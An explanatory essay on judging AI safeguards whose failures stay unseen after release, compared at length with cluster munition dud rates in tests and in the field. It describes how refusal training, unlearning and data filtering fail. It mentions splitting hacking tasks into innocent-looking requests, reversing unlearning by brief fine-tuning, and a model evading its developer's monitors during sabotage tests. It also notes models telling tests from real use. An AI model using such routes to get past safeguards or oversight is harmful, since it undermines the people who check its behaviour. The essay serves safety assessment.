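# Judging AI safeguards whose failures cannot be seen after deployment

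## What it means for a safeguard to fail unseen

An AI safeguard is a measure a developer takes to keep a model from helping with harm, such as training it to refuse requests for weapon designs or removing the relevant knowledge from it. Developers test safeguards before release and publish the results, usually as percentages. In the system card (the safety document published with a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model responded harmlessly to 99.53 percent of harmful test requests on claude.ai, the company's consumer website. A regulator, a business customer, or the developer's own safety staff then has to judge how far to trust such a number. The tests had a known number of requests and a grade for every response. After release, nobody knows how many people will make harmful requests, not every response is graded, and a person who gets a useful answer to a harmful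 request has little reason to tell anybody.

Engineers who work on protective equipment call each occasion on which a safeguard has to work a *demand*. One harmful request to a chatbot is an example. The *failure rate* is the share of demands on which the safeguard does not do its job. What counts as one demand is partly a choice, and that choice affects the measured failure rate. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on suicide and self-harm without the instructions that claude.ai adds, it found 99.30 percent of replies to single requests harmless, but judged the model's behaviour appropriate throughout in only 60 percent of longer conversations.

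The *conditions of use* are the mix of situations and users that a safeguard meets after release. Anthropic also gave its full set of harmful requests to the same model through the programming interface for software companies, with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places ahead of the user's words). The harmless share fell to 94.67 percent, so the failure rate rose about elevenfold, from 0.47 percent to 5.33 percent. Neither figure is the rate that the public will meet, since Anthropic ran both tests without the extra filters it uses in production, and real users do not draw their requests from a test set. Tests can also overstate the failure rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its error rates do not represent average traffic because the company built its test conversations around cases that earlier models handled badly. The ratio of the failure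 rate in real use to the rate in tests is the *test-to-field gap*, and it can be above or below one.

A *silent failure* is one that the people responsible for the safeguard do not see when it happens. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a study of a language-model agent in continuous service, defines it slightly differently, as a failure whose error signal never reaches a human in a form they can act on. People found roughly 70 percent of the silent failures in that study by reading the product as a user would and noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow. This worked because the reader wanted the product to do its job, whereas someone who has just obtained forbidden instructions did not want the safeguard to work.

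### How three safeguards fail

*Refusal training* teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves it with the knowledge to answer them. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for replies that human raters prefer. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, class this as suppressing a capability rather than removing it, and note that determined questioning can still elicit the behaviour. When refusal training fails, the model answers the harmful request as fluently as it would a harmless one. The user wanted the answer and so has little reason to report it. The developer can notice the failure only by keeping the conversation and having a person or a program check it. When the model makes the opposite error and refuses a harmless request, the user is annoyed and has good reason to complain. A developer who relied on complaints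 would therefore learn far more about excessive caution than about harmful answers.

*Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen piece of knowledge or skill. The developer picks a "forget set" of examples to erase and a "retain set" to preserve, then adjusts the model until it does badly on the first and still does well on the second. The failure is plain if the model still answers questions about the erased subject. In other cases, the knowledge seems to be gone at release but returns when somebody trains the model a little further. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, report that such training can reverse unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. Someone who does this on purpose knows that the knowledge has returned and keeps it. Siddiqui and colleagues add that knowledge can also return by accident. A firm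 that adapts a model to its own business might restore a dangerous skill and never ask the question that would reveal it.

*Training-data filtering* removes documents on a dangerous subject from the data before the model learns from them. (Filtering and unlearning are both forms of *capability removal*.) The filter has to find nearly all the relevant documents, and even then, according to Siddiqui and colleagues, the model may work out the missing material from harmless sources. A refusal may fail on one wording and hold on the next, but a skill that survived filtering is available to every user who asks, unless another safeguard blocks it. The developer is well placed to find the skill by testing for it before release, though removing it may require an expensive new round of training. After release, the first person to find it may be someone who wants to use it. Bengio and colleagues cite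 early evidence that filtering works better against complex behaviour, such as help with developing weapons, than against simple behaviour, such as offensive text. Anyone can recognise offensive text, but it takes an expert to tell whether a weapons protocol would work, so the failures that matter most here are hard to recognise even when someone sees the output.

### Degrees of visibility

When a web service crashes, the failure is obvious. Monitoring software pages an engineer, and customers complain within minutes. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* is a handbook for the engineers who keep the company's services running, and its chapter *Monitoring Distributed Systems* describes an alert as a sign that something is broken and somebody needs to fix it now. The handbook also separates explicit errors, such as the code 500 that signals a server fault, from implicit ones, in which the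 server returns the code for success with the wrong content. A harmful answer from a chatbot is an implicit error, because the request completes normally and the system records a success.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 AI incidents with verifiable public sources. In 19 of them, no monitoring alert fired, and the failure was found through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. None of the infrastructure failures was silent in this way, but 62 percent of the 13 safety and compliance incidents were. The true proportions could be higher or lower, because routine crashes seldom become public incidents and the sample cannot include failures that nobody found.

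It helps to sort failures into four levels, according to what the party responsible for the safeguard can come to know.

| Visibility | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Seen at once | An output filter catches a harmful reply as the model writes it | Practically nothing, for the original developer |
| Seen later by someone else | A researcher reports a jailbreak (a prompt built to get round refusals) | Investigators trace harmful material to an altered copy |
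| Seen only in totals | Graders flag a rising share of sampled conversations | Cases of some kind of abuse rise after a release |
| Never seen | A user splits a harmful task into parts that each look innocent | A user retrains a private copy and tells nobody |

A *hosted model* runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can log its use. Anthropic, for example, screens all traffic to Fable 5.1 with a probe that reads the model's internal activity, and passes anything that looks related to hacking to a second model, which decides whether to block it. Such a system moves many failures to the top of the table, but not all, because a log is useful only if a person or program recognises the failure in it. Testers from Trajectory Labs, a firm hired by Anthropic, split hacking tasks into requests that were each defensive or educational, and never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall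 aim. Four sessions ended with a working attack, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic points out that its policy allows each of those requests on its own, so whether the safeguard failed depends on whether it is meant to judge single requests or the whole plan. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers ask it to carry out sabotage.

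An *open-weight model* is one whose files anyone can download, alter and run out of the developer's sight. The developer has no logs of this use and depends on outside evidence. According to Bengio and colleagues, altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Whatever safeguards those models had did not hold, but their failure rate is unknown because nobody counted the attempts.

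*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that evaluation and governance still treat safety failures as if they were immediately recognizable, and proposes that developers aim for errors that stay visible, contestable, containable and recoverable. This is a reasonable aim for a hosted service. But once developers release a model's weights, they can no longer see most of its errors, which also become much harder to contest, contain or recover from.

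### Hidden failures in protective equipment

Maintenance engineers met this problem long before AI developers did. Nowlan and Heap's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), a study sponsored by the US Department of Defense, lists four kinds of scheduled maintenance task, one of which is inspecting equipment for failures that the operating crew could not have noticed. Engineers call such a fault a *hidden failure*. It occurs in a protective device and becomes apparent only when somebody needs the device. If a standby radio breaks while the main radio works, the crew doesn't learn of the fault until the main radio breaks too. Ordinary functions have no hidden failures, according to Efficient Plant's *Failure Finding* (1998), because operators notice the loss of anything they are using.

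US Army Materiel Command's *Guide to Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1985) gives an example in which a hidden failure makes disaster a hundred times more likely. Suppose two items each have a 0.99 chance of surviving a flight, and disaster follows only if both fail. If both work at takeoff and fail independently, the chance of disaster is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one flight in 10,000. If the first item has already failed without the crew noticing, the chance of disaster is the chance that the second fails, which is 0.01, or one flight in 100.

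The same arithmetic applies to AI developers who stack safeguards, for example by adding a *backup layer*, such as an output filter, to catch harmful requests that refusal training fails to stop. If each layer stops 99 percent of the harmful requests that reach it, one in 10,000 gets through, but if an update has disconnected the filter without anyone noticing, one in 100 does. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* describes a similar failure in a program built to catch silent failures. The program produced ten of its own during development, including one in which the part that should have enforced its verdicts did nothing.

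Engineers look for hidden failures with failure-finding tests. To check a fire alarm, for example, a technician blows smoke at the detector and listens for the bell. Efficient Plant reports that up to 40 percent of the ways a modern industrial system can fail are hidden, yet many maintenance programmes covered fewer than a third of the protective devices on site. Staff knew about another third but ignored them, and often nobody knew the rest existed.

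Some safety devices cannot be tested without destroying them. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, gives the example of canisters of powder that suppress explosions. In its guidance on control systems, HSE also asks that a protection system indicate both that a demand has occurred and that the system has taken the necessary action. An AI safeguard often cannot do this, because a model would have to recognise a request as harmful to signal a demand, and failing to recognise it is frequently the failure.

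AI safeguards differ from alarms and valves in two ways. First, a valve works until it sticks, so a test this morning is good evidence that it will work this afternoon. A model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) do not wear out. The model fails on some inputs from the first day, and the inputs it receives change as users find new wordings and share them. Second, a smoke detector responds in the same way to a technician's smoke and to a fire, but a model may not. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that it has become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use. This *evaluation awareness* may change how a model behaves, so passing a test may be weaker evidence for a model than for a smoke detector.

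### Why an absence of reports is weak evidence

Suppose that nobody has reported a failure six months after release. The number of reports a developer should expect is the number of harmful requests multiplied by the failure rate and by the chance that any given failure leads to a report. The following figures are invented.

| Situation | Harmful demands | Failure rate | Failures | Chance of a report per failure | Expected reports |
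|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard works | 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.5 |
| Failures go unreported | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 |
| Hardly anyone has tried | 10 | 50% | 5 | 1 in 10 | 0.5 |

In each situation, the chance of receiving no reports is about 60 percent, even though the highest failure rate is 5,000 times the lowest. Evidence should change a judge's opinion only to the extent that it is more probable under one hypothesis than another, and the absence of reports is equally probable under all three. Six months without reports should therefore leave an undecided judge just as undecided.

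A lack of reports is sometimes informative. If people reported half of the failures in the second situation, the developer would expect 500 reports, and receiving none would practically rule that situation out. To draw that conclusion, the judge needs to know that many people tried and that failures tend to become known. Both are true when a service with paying customers crashes, but the judge usually doesn't know whether either is true of a model that may have helped somebody make a poison.

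OpenAI is cautious about a clean record even when the number of trials is known. GPT-6 Astra did not attack any of the decoy targets planted in a set of very hard hacking exercises, but OpenAI writes in the system card that this result does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real settings. After release, the number of trials is often unknown too.

### The order of the judge's work

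Neither the published percentage nor a lack of reported failures after release settles how often a safeguard fails, so the judge has to build up an answer in stages. The judge can start with cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bomblets, because people did count their failures and found dud rates on the ground far higher than those in tests. The next steps are to work out how high the safeguard's failure rate could be, given the number of tests and their results, and to test whether the safeguard removes a capability or only suppresses it. Measurement has to continue after release, by whatever means the form of release allows. The judge can then use the failure rate to estimate how much harm the safeguard averts, which also depends on how many harmful requests the model receives and what people do when it refuses them. Finally, the judge needs a rule for making decisions when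 nobody can check the failure rate.

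## Cluster munition dud rates in tests and in the field

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or aircraft bomb that opens in the air and scatters bomblets, also called *submunitions*, over a target. Each bomblet should explode when it lands. One that does not explode as intended and stays on the ground is a *dud*, and the *dud rate* is the share of bomblets that become duds. Every bomblet that hits the ground is one demand, so the dud rate is the weapon's failure rate.

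The gun crew that fires a cluster munition may be 20 kilometres away, with no way to tell whether 49 bomblets exploded or only 45. But a dud stays where it fell, so a clearance team can find it months later and record its type and location.

### From the gun to the ground

*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) describes how artillery shells release the M85, a bomblet that Israel Military Industries designed because older American types failed so often. One shell carries 49 of them in stacks. The gun crew sets a timer in the shell's nose so that the shell opens 400 to 600 metres above the ground. A powder charge then pushes the bomblets out through the back, and the shell's spin throws most of them outwards, so they land in a rough ring or ellipse.

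A bomblet leaves the shell unarmed. Its detonator sits in a slide, out of line with the striker, the pin that sets it off. The bomblet's spin pulls a locking pin away from the slide. A ribbon on top catches the air, turns the bomblet nose down and unscrews the striker, whose tip has also been holding the slide in place. The slide then moves the detonator under the striker, which arms the bomblet. When the bomblet lands, the striker drops onto the detonator, which sets off the main charge.

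Most older bomblets have only this impact fuze. The M85 also has a backup self-destruct device, which should destroy the bomblet before anyone comes near if it fails to explode on impact. As the slide moves across, a second pin lights a slow-burning powder, which should set off the detonator 15 seconds later, normally five to seven seconds after the bomblet lands. The device can prevent only some duds, because the same movement of the slide arms the bomblet and lights the powder. If the slide jams, neither fuze works and the bomblet becomes a dud.

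### The Gulf War, 1991

American bomblets killed at least 25 American military personnel during the Gulf War, according to *Operation Desert Storm* (1993), a report by GAO (then the General Accounting Office), which investigates government programmes for the US Congress. Two members of Congress had asked GAO to find out, among other things, whether dud rates exceeded the Army's limits.

The best figures GAO could find came from *acceptance tests*. Factories make shells and rockets in batches called lots, and the Army fires a sample from each lot before accepting the rest. In these tests, the M42 and M46 bomblets in artillery shells had dud rates of 2 to 3.3 percent, within the Army's limit of 5 percent. The M77 bomblets in rockets had dud rates of 2 to 23 percent, depending on the lot. A launcher generally fires 12 rockets with 644 bomblets in each, so at those rates a full load would leave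 between 154 and 1,777 duds.

The 23 percent dud rate at the top of that range may not apply to the war, because testers had cooled those rockets to −32°C and the Army had not retested them at wartime temperatures. Still, when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, more than half of the Army's 133 rocket lots had shown dud rates above 5 percent in their acceptance tests. The Army could accept these lots because 5 percent was a goal for rockets, not a requirement.

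There is no official field rate to compare with these results, because the Army did not record how many rounds of each type it fired or how many bomblets failed to explode. GAO warned that combat rates might differ from test rates, but it used the test results because it had no better data.

GAO's *Military Operations* (2002) collected some battlefield estimates of dud rates from military documents. Before the war, units had expected 2 to 4 percent of bomblets to fail. An Army study later put the overall rate at 8 percent. A bomb disposal commander estimated at least 15 to 20 percent for some Army bomblets in the area one division had occupied, and disposal staff estimated 40 percent for Air Force bomblets in another area. One Defense Department document gave 10 to 20 percent for the M77.

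These field estimates are the judgments of experienced people, not measurements. Someone who walks across a battlefield can count the duds, but has to guess the dud rate without knowing how many bomblets were fired. Sand had also buried an unknown number of duds. For the M77, the field estimate lies within the range found in the acceptance tests. A commander who expected 2 to 4 percent would not have had the fair warning that those test results gave to anyone who read them.

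### Land mines that should have destroyed themselves

American forces also reported scattering about 118,000 small land mines from aircraft and artillery shells during the war. These mines lie on the surface until a vehicle or a person sets them off, and a timer is meant to destroy any that remain after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The self-destruct device has to work when that time runs out.

The Defense Department put the device's failure rate at 0.01 percent, based on proving-ground tests of nearly 67,000 mines that left no live mines behind. At that rate, the mines used in the war should have left about 12 duds. Conventional Munitions Systems, an American company that Kuwait hired to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield, reported finding 1,977 there, nearly 170 times the number expected from the entire war.

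In a written objection to GAO, the Department of Defense called the company's data questionable and alleged that staff had misidentified ordnance and confused the names of mine systems. For example, the company reported 746 duds of the RAAM, an anti-tank mine fired by artillery, but American forces had fired only 432. The department also complained that GAO had made the mines' failure rate look too high by confusing mines with other unexploded ordnance.

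GAO answered that the Defense Department had supplied no figures of its own, and that one of the department's studies had used the same company's data to estimate the cost of clearing a battlefield. The department's programme manager for mines had visited the operation and thought its methods and records thorough and accurate. Kuwait paid for cleared ground, not for each item found, so the company had no obvious reason to inflate its count. But GAO did not examine the evidence behind the count, and nobody explained the surplus RAAMs.

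The RAAM discrepancy casts doubt on the count, but the dud rate is far above the official rate even if we exclude every mine fired by artillery and count only the Gator, which aircraft drop. The services reported using 116,770 Gators, and the company found 1,046 as duds. That is 0.9 percent, about 90 times the official rate. Poor records of how many mines were used cannot explain the difference either. For 1,977 duds to be 0.01 percent of the mines used, American forces would have had to scatter almost 20 million. They had taken about 2.2 million to the region, and the entire national stockpile held about 19 million.

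The two sides may disagree partly because the proving-ground result covered live mines, while the company counted every mine its staff found, including some that may never have armed. In tests of the Gator, 3 to 5 percent of the mines that survived landing failed to arm. The Army itself told soldiers in its 1998 field manual that 2 to 5 percent of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended, which is 200 to 500 times the rate that the mine programme's managers gave GAO.

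The company also reported 117,845 duds that were not mines, including 10,288 of the Army's M42, M46 and M77 bomblets. A dud rate cannot be calculated from these numbers because nobody knows how many bomblets fell in that sector.

### Conflicting official figures

Official sources disagreed on the dud rate for the same type of bomblet. *The Current U.S. Cluster Munition Stockpile*, a 2005 Human Rights Watch briefing, compares their figures. The Defense Department told Congress in October 2004 that the bomblets in its 155 mm artillery shells failed 3 percent of the time, but the figure in a July 2000 Army study was 14 percent. For the M77 bomblet, the department's new figure was 5 percent, compared with an earlier one of 16 to 23 percent. The department said its newer figures came from acceptance tests and tests of stored ammunition.

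Human Rights Watch was a critic of these weapons, but it took both sets of numbers from government documents, and GAO also reports that the Army study found a rate above 14 percent for artillery-fired M42s and M46s. If the United States had fired all of the roughly 402 million artillery bomblets it held, they would have left about 12 million duds at the lower rate and 56 million at the higher one.

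The gap is sometimes small. For the BLU-97, an air-dropped bomblet, the department reported a dud rate of 4 to 6 percent, and United Nations clearance operations in Kosovo found 7 percent, according to Human Rights Watch.

In 2004 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, set out to make a methodologically sound assessment of how often American munitions fail in combat, but could not. Its chairman, Kenneth Israel (2005), reported in *Munitions System Reliability* that no method existed for determining and documenting combat failure rates, and that the available data were inconsistent, largely anecdotal and often from questionable sources. Tests of stored ammunition gave accurate results for the day and place of the test, but testers normally ran them in ideal conditions.

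The Defense Science Board also criticized figures from outside the military, most of which it considered unscientific. It pointed out that a few duds in a town can make a weapon seem unreliable whatever its true dud rate, while large numbers in empty country may go unnoticed. It recommended a database of the type, quantity and location of all munitions fired. Such a database would have supplied the number of demands, which was missing from the Gulf War estimates.

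### The M85 in Iraq and on the test range

By 2007, governments were negotiating a treaty on cluster munitions, and some wanted to exempt bomblets with self-destruct devices. The M85 was central to the debate because many people considered it the most reliable bomblet available. The evidence on it was also unusually good, since two armies had used it in war and several governments had tested it.

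British artillery fired 102,802 M85 bomblets in southern Iraq in 2003. Commanders assumed a dud rate of 0.74 percent, the result of the British acceptance tests, which would have meant about 760 duds. But Knut Furunes, a Norwegian bomb disposal expert who worked in the area, told King and colleagues that, as he remembered it, a shell normally left two or three duds, and sometimes four. Each shell held 49 bomblets, so his account implies a dud rate of roughly 4 to 8 percent, or between 4,000 and 8,000 duds.

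King and colleagues treat this recollection as an indication, not a measurement, because clearance was haphazard and nobody kept systematic records. The recollection is also biased upwards, since a disposal expert has no reason to visit a spot where a shell left no duds. But that bias is too small to explain the difference between the two accounts. If the true rate were 0.74 percent and bomblets failed independently, only about one in six of the shells that left any duds would leave more than one.

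In test firings in Norway, British M85s had a dud rate of 2.3 percent in 2005, and Norway's own stock had a rate of 2.04 percent. The results embarrassed the Norwegian government, which had promised a rate below 1 percent, and the defence minister ordered a larger test. In 2006 the Norwegians fired 192 shells at a range where sensors recorded the time and position of every explosion. Of their 9,408 bomblets, 104 were duds, or 1.11 percent. The British defence ministry combined its 2.3 percent with the older 0.74 percent and announced a rate of 1.9 percent.

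The manufacturer quoted a much lower number, a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 percent, which counts only armed duds. To test whether unarmed duds are safe, Norwegian researchers tumbled them in cement mixers to imitate rough handling and transport. Of 93 unarmed M85s, 18 exploded. In the 2006 test, only 9 of the 104 duds were armed, so the manufacturer's definition would have cut the measured failure rate by more than 90 percent.

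### Counting shells from debris in Lebanon

Israel fired M85s and many more of the older American bomblets into southern Lebanon during its 34-day war with Hezbollah in 2006. The Israeli army did not release records of where it fired them or how many it used, so King and colleagues had to work out the number of bomblets from what the shells left behind.

When a shell opens in the air, its base falls among the bomblets or behind them. The empty casing lands beyond them in the direction of fire, usually leaving a distinct crater, and the metal plate that pushed the bomblets out may also land farther ahead. Surveyors mapped these pieces, along with ribbons, packing material and the small holes made by exploding bomblets. They also questioned landowners and goat herders, some of whom had marked duds with piles of stones. If the debris showed how many shells had opened over a site, the surveyors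 multiplied that number by 49 to get the number of bomblets.

To count the duds, clearance workers then searched the surface and used detectors to check the soil to a depth of 20 centimetres. They photographed each dud and recorded its position. At one site near the village of Aytarun, they found seven. The Lebanese army had already destroyed 11 more at spots the surveyors could identify, and another had exploded and killed a goat, for a total of 19. The surveyors also found four shell bases, though one probably belonged to a shell that had scattered its bomblets elsewhere. They still assumed four shells, or 196 bomblets, and calculated a dud rate of at least 9.6 percent, which would have been 12.9 percent if they had assumed three.

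A second site near Aytarun had 17 duds from three shells, a dud rate of 11.5 percent. At Bafliyah, farther west, a single shell left six duds, or 12.2 percent.

Three more shells had come down at Bafliyah without opening properly. Some hit the ground intact and at least one opened only about ten metres up, and together they left 43 duds. King and colleagues excluded these shells to measure the reliability of the bomblet rather than the shell. With them included, the dud rate for the whole site is 25 percent. The lower rate counts only bomblets that a shell released correctly as demands, while the 25 percent rate counts every bomblet that arrived. An engineer improving the fuze needs the lower rate, but a farmer who wants to know how dangerous an attack has left the land needs the higher one.

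At three other sites, the surveyors could not tell from the debris how many shells had opened, so they reasoned from the number of duds instead. At one site, a film showed about 20 duds in an area 50 metres square. If only 1 percent of bomblets had failed, 40 shells would have had to hit that area, which would have left obvious traces. The surveyors concluded that the dud rate was well above 1 percent but did not give a figure.

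### How far to trust the Lebanon figures

The three firm results come from a very small sample of eight shells and 392 bomblets. Of the bomblets, 42 were duds, or 10.7 percent. King and colleagues were not trying to estimate an average for the war, and their results cannot be used as one. Another clearance organisation, Mines Advisory Group, estimated a dud rate of only 1.5 to 3 percent at a different M85 site, but its visit was brief and it expected a full search to find more duds.

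The choice of sites also inflates the figures. A location entered the records because somebody had found unexploded bomblets there, so surveyors would have missed any shell whose bomblets all worked. If the true dud rate was 1.11 percent, as in the Norwegian test of 2006, and bomblets failed independently, about 58 percent of shells would leave no duds, and the apparent dud rate among the rest would be 2.6 percent. This selection can more than double a low rate, but it cannot turn 1 percent into 10 percent. The effect could be larger if failures came in clusters, for example because some shells belonged to a bad batch.

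Without Israeli firing records, nobody can check the number of shells independently. If the surveyors overlooked some, the true dud rates are lower than the published ones. But for the true rate to be 1.11 percent, the 42 duds would have to have come from about 77 shells, and the surveyors would have to have missed nearly 70 of them while finding traces of eight. The true rates could also be higher than the published ones, since people had removed duds before the surveyors came and some may have lain deeper than the detectors searched.

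One of the authors, Grethe Østern, also had a stake in the result, because she advised Norwegian People's Aid, which published the study, on cluster munition policy. The Norwegian foreign ministry paid for the work in the year treaty talks began in Oslo, and the study argues against an exemption for self-destructing bomblets. Østern's co-authors were Colin King, a former British Army bomb disposal officer, and Ove Dullum, the chief scientist of Norway's defence research establishment. A sceptical reader might discount the study's conclusions about the treaty, but the counts are harder to dismiss, because the authors published them site by site and usually chose the option that gave a lower dud rate where the evidence was doubtful.

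### The size of the gap

| Weapon | Tests and official figures | Real use | Basis of the figure from real use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M42 and M46 artillery bomblets | 2–3.3% (acceptance tests); 14% (Army study, 2000); 3% (report to Congress, 2004) | At least 15–20% for some Army bomblets, Gulf War | A disposal commander's estimate, not specific to these types | GAO (1993), GAO (2002), Human Rights Watch |
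| M77 rocket bomblets | 2–23% (acceptance tests); 5% (report to Congress, 2004) | 10–20%, Gulf War | A Defense Department document | GAO (1993), GAO (2002), Human Rights Watch |
| Self-destructing land mines | 0.01% (proving ground) | 1.7%, or 0.9% for Gators alone, Kuwait | One contractor's count, divided by all mines reported used | GAO (2002) |
| BLU-97 aircraft bomblets | 4–6% (report to Congress, 2004) | 7%, Kosovo | United Nations clearance operations | Human Rights Watch |
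| M85, British stock | 0.74% (assumption in 2003); 2.3% (range test) | 4–8%, Iraq | A disposal expert's recollection | King and colleagues |
| M85, Norwegian stock | 2.04% and 1.11% (range tests) | None | Norway had not used it in combat | King and colleagues |
| M85, Israeli stock | 0.06% (manufacturer, armed duds only) | 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%, Lebanon | Survey of duds and shell debris at three sites | King and colleagues |

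The gap between the M85's dud rates in tests and in the field depends heavily on which test result is used. The combined rate in Lebanon, 10.7 percent, is about 14 times the rate Britain assumed, 10 times the rate in the large Norwegian test, and just under 5 times the rate in the British range test. All three comparisons are imperfect because the bomblets in Lebanon came from Israel's stock, while those tested on the range came from Britain's and Norway's.

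The British figures allow a closer comparison because they cover one country's stock both on the range and in combat. The rates differ by a factor of only about 2 to 3.5, but the combat figure rests on one man's memory. British commanders in Iraq had a further problem unrelated to battlefield conditions, because the 0.74 percent dud rate they relied on was only about a third of the rate British bomblets showed on the Norwegian range two years later.

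## Why the munition tests came out too low

Most official dud rates for the M85 came from firings by careful crews onto ground that suited the fuze. Officials and the manufacturer then counted or combined the results in ways that lowered some of the figures further. To find out what had gone wrong, King and colleagues examined duds from Lebanon and the Norwegian test range, and studied how governments test these weapons.

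### Flat, hard ground

The Norwegian range at Hjerkinn is an open field of sand and gravel in the mountains, 400 metres by 600. An M85 bomblet weighs about 300 grams and lands at roughly 40 metres per second. On gravel it stops abruptly, which throws the striker onto the detonator. Mud, snow or undergrowth stops it more gently, and the striker may not hit hard enough. The bomblet's ribbon can also catch on a tree branch and leave the bomblet hanging there, armed.

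*Cluster weapons* (Dullum, 2008) reports dud rates above 50 percent in snow for some bomblets of the M85's general type. A British defence minister told Parliament that 15 years of American test data showed a dud rate of 5 to 10 percent for rocket bomblets, depending on ground conditions and range (Hansard, 2003). But Kenneth Israel's task force found that American testers normally checked stored ammunition on ideal surfaces such as desert hardpan.

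Testers have practical reasons to avoid difficult conditions. The Norwegians suspended their 2006 firings for a day because the noise from winds above 20 knots interfered with the sensors that detected explosions by sound.

Adding one difficult condition does not necessarily make a test reliable either. In 1999 the Norwegians planted spruce trees on the range, saw no bomblets catch in them, and concluded that vegetation had no effect on the dud rate. But in Lebanon, olive trees caught a large number of bomblets.

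Testers sometimes choose conditions harsher than those of the war, as the Americans did when they cooled M77 rockets to −32°C. A test result is therefore not always the lowest failure rate a munition can achieve, although Østern describes it that way in *M85 study revisited*. A judge should list the conditions that a test left out and work out whether each would raise or lower the failure rate.

### Strain from the gun

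Gun crews reach more distant targets by loading more propellant, which makes the shell fly and spin faster. The M85 bomblet needs spin to arm, but too much spin damages it. Inside the shell, the fuze of each bomblet sits in the hollow base of the next. As the stacks fly apart, one bomblet can lever against its neighbour and crimp the slot that the slide has to move through. The slide weighs only 4.5 grams and cannot push past the dent, so the bomblet never arms. Fast spin can also bend the small tab that holds the locking pin's spring in place.

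The Norwegian test of 2006 used two sizes of charge.

| Propellant | Speed leaving the gun | Bomblets | Duds | Dud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 modules | 636 m/s | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92% |
| 5 modules | 791 m/s | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47% |
| Both | | 9,408 | 104 | 1.11% |

If bomblets failed independently, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in 50. But Norway publicised the average, which depends on how many shells the testers fired with each charge. They fired 128 with the smaller charge and 64 with the larger. If they had reversed those numbers, the average would have been 1.29 percent. The M85 would have met Norway's 1 percent limit if they had used only the smaller charge.

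Crews in a war would probably use large charges more often than the testers did. The shell is an extended-range type, and King and colleagues say such shells are commonly fired with high charges only. Several armies, including the Israeli army, also have guns with longer barrels that can take a sixth charge module and fire the shell at 930 metres per second. The test did not cover that charge because the Norwegian guns could not fire it. Anyone judging a safeguard should ask for a separate result under the heaviest strain expected in use.

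### A backup layer that the test barely used

The M85's self-destruct device is a backup for bomblets that have armed but have not exploded on landing. The Norwegian sensors timed each explosion, so the testers could tell which ones the device had caused.

| What happened | Bomblets |
|---|---|
| Exploded without the self-destruct device | 9,278 |
| Armed, then destroyed by the device | 26 |
| Armed, but the device failed | 9 |
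| Never armed | 95 |
| Total | 9,408 |

Only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets needed the device. It worked 26 times and failed 9, so its own failure rate was 9 ÷ 35, or about 26 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 12 to 43 percent, although earlier Norwegian tests had also found that the device failed 20 to 30 percent of the time.

Without the device, there would have been 104 + 26 = 130 duds, so the device cut the dud rate from 1.38 to 1.11 percent. Even a perfect device would have cut it only to 1.01 percent, because 95 of those 130 bomblets had never armed. Since a perfect device and a useless one would have produced such similar dud rates, the overall rate is almost no guide to how well the device works.

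The device matters much more on soft ground. If soft ground stopped, say, 10 percent of bomblets from exploding on impact, and the device still failed 26 percent of the time, about 2.6 percent of all bomblets would remain as armed duds. Adding the 1 percent that never armed gives a dud rate of about 3.6 percent, more than three times the published average. The rate would be 1 percent if the device always worked and 11 percent if it never did.

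The 26 percent figure may be wrong for soft ground. The impact fuze and the self-destruct device share a detonator. On gravel, an armed bomblet that fails to explode quite likely has a faulty detonator, which would also stop the device from working. On soft ground, many more bomblets would fail because they landed gently, and the device should be able to destroy most of those. But the device's slow-burning powder tends to age faster than other components. According to Dullum, the powder in such devices can fail to light, go out partway, or burn to the end without setting off the detonator.

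In 2007, a member of the British Parliament asked how often the M85's self-destruct device failed. The minister replied that about 2 percent of bomblets had failed on average across all test and acceptance firings (Hansard, 2007). That average does not give the device's failure rate, for the reason the Norwegian numbers show.

Governments still cite self-destruct devices as a reason to keep cluster munitions. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions did not exempt bomblets just because they have one. Lithuania has since withdrawn from the treaty, saying that newer munitions with such features reduce the danger to civilians. In response, Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of re-release* (2025), published with a new release of the M85 study, states that no new cluster munition meaningfully changes the study's conclusions. The organisation campaigns against these weapons, so its statement is not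 conclusive, but a low overall dud rate from a test range with hard ground would not support Lithuania's claim either.

AI developers who stack safeguards face the same difficulty. If testers send 10,000 harmful requests to a model whose refusal training stops 99.5 percent of them, the output filter behind it receives only 50 harmful replies. If users later find a wording that gets past refusal training 10 percent of the time, the filter will face a load that nobody has tested. The two layers may also share a weakness, as the M85's two fuzes do, if a disguise that gets a harmful request past the model also keeps the filter from detecting the harmful reply. A judge should ask how many times the backup layer was needed during testing and how often it failed when it was.

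### Duds that did not count

King and colleagues use an invented example to show the effect of the manufacturer's "hazardous dud rate", which counts only armed duds. If 5,000 bomblets leave 350 duds, the dud rate is 7 percent. If only 35 of those duds are armed, the hazardous dud rate is 0.7 percent. *"Dangerous dud rate" is misleading*, by Norwegian People's Aid, reports that Germany proposed a ban on bomblets with a "dangerous dud rate" of 1 percent or more. That ban would not have covered the bomblets in the example.

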